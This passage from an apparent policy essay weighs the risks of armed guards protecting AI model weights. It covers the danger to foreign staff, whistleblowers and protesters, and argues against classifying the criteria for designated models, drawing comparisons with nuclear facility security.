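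Mint's article also reports that an advocacy group called for more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. A guard who has heard that foreign staff are a threat may be quicker to assume that a Chinese researcher running for a train is a thief. Plutonium plants have a similar problem, but they can screen everyone for radiation at the exit, regardless of where they were born.

Whistleblowers are a harder case than spies because they may copy files for a good reason. Suppose an engineer finds that her company hid a test showing that its model could help make a germ weapon. She copies the results to a drive to take to a regulator. The guards know only that she copied something from a restricted system, so they can't tell her from a thief. She would hardly ever need the weights, so the rule on deadly force could exclude documents and test results without losing much. But this protects her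 only if the guards know what is on the drive, and a guard who is unsure could reasonably believe that it holds the weights. A way to send evidence to the regulator from inside the building would protect her better, because nobody would have to carry it past an armed guard.

Secrecy would make this worse. The Energy Department publishes the grounds on which its guards may shoot and the quantities that matter, so a worker at a plutonium plant can find out which thefts could get him killed. The government measures hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and a list of designated models might be classified too. An engineer could then carry a drive without knowing that guards were allowed to kill over it. The government has a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since they could teach people how to attack. It has much less reason to hide the criteria or the names of the models.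 Spies can already learn which models are worth stealing from the companies' announcements.

Demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026 to call for a pause in AI development, so guards at these companies can expect protesters. A rule that covered only theft of a listed file would give guards no new reason to shoot someone who blocked a door or climbed a fence. But officials might put the guards and warning signs around a whole office. At Y-12, several fences and a thick wall stood between the protesters and the uranium, which gave the guard time to see that they were harmless. An office building in a city may have only a lobby and a locked door. Keeping the weights in a separate, well-protected building would reduce the risk of guards shooting protesters and give thieves fewer chances to copy the weights.
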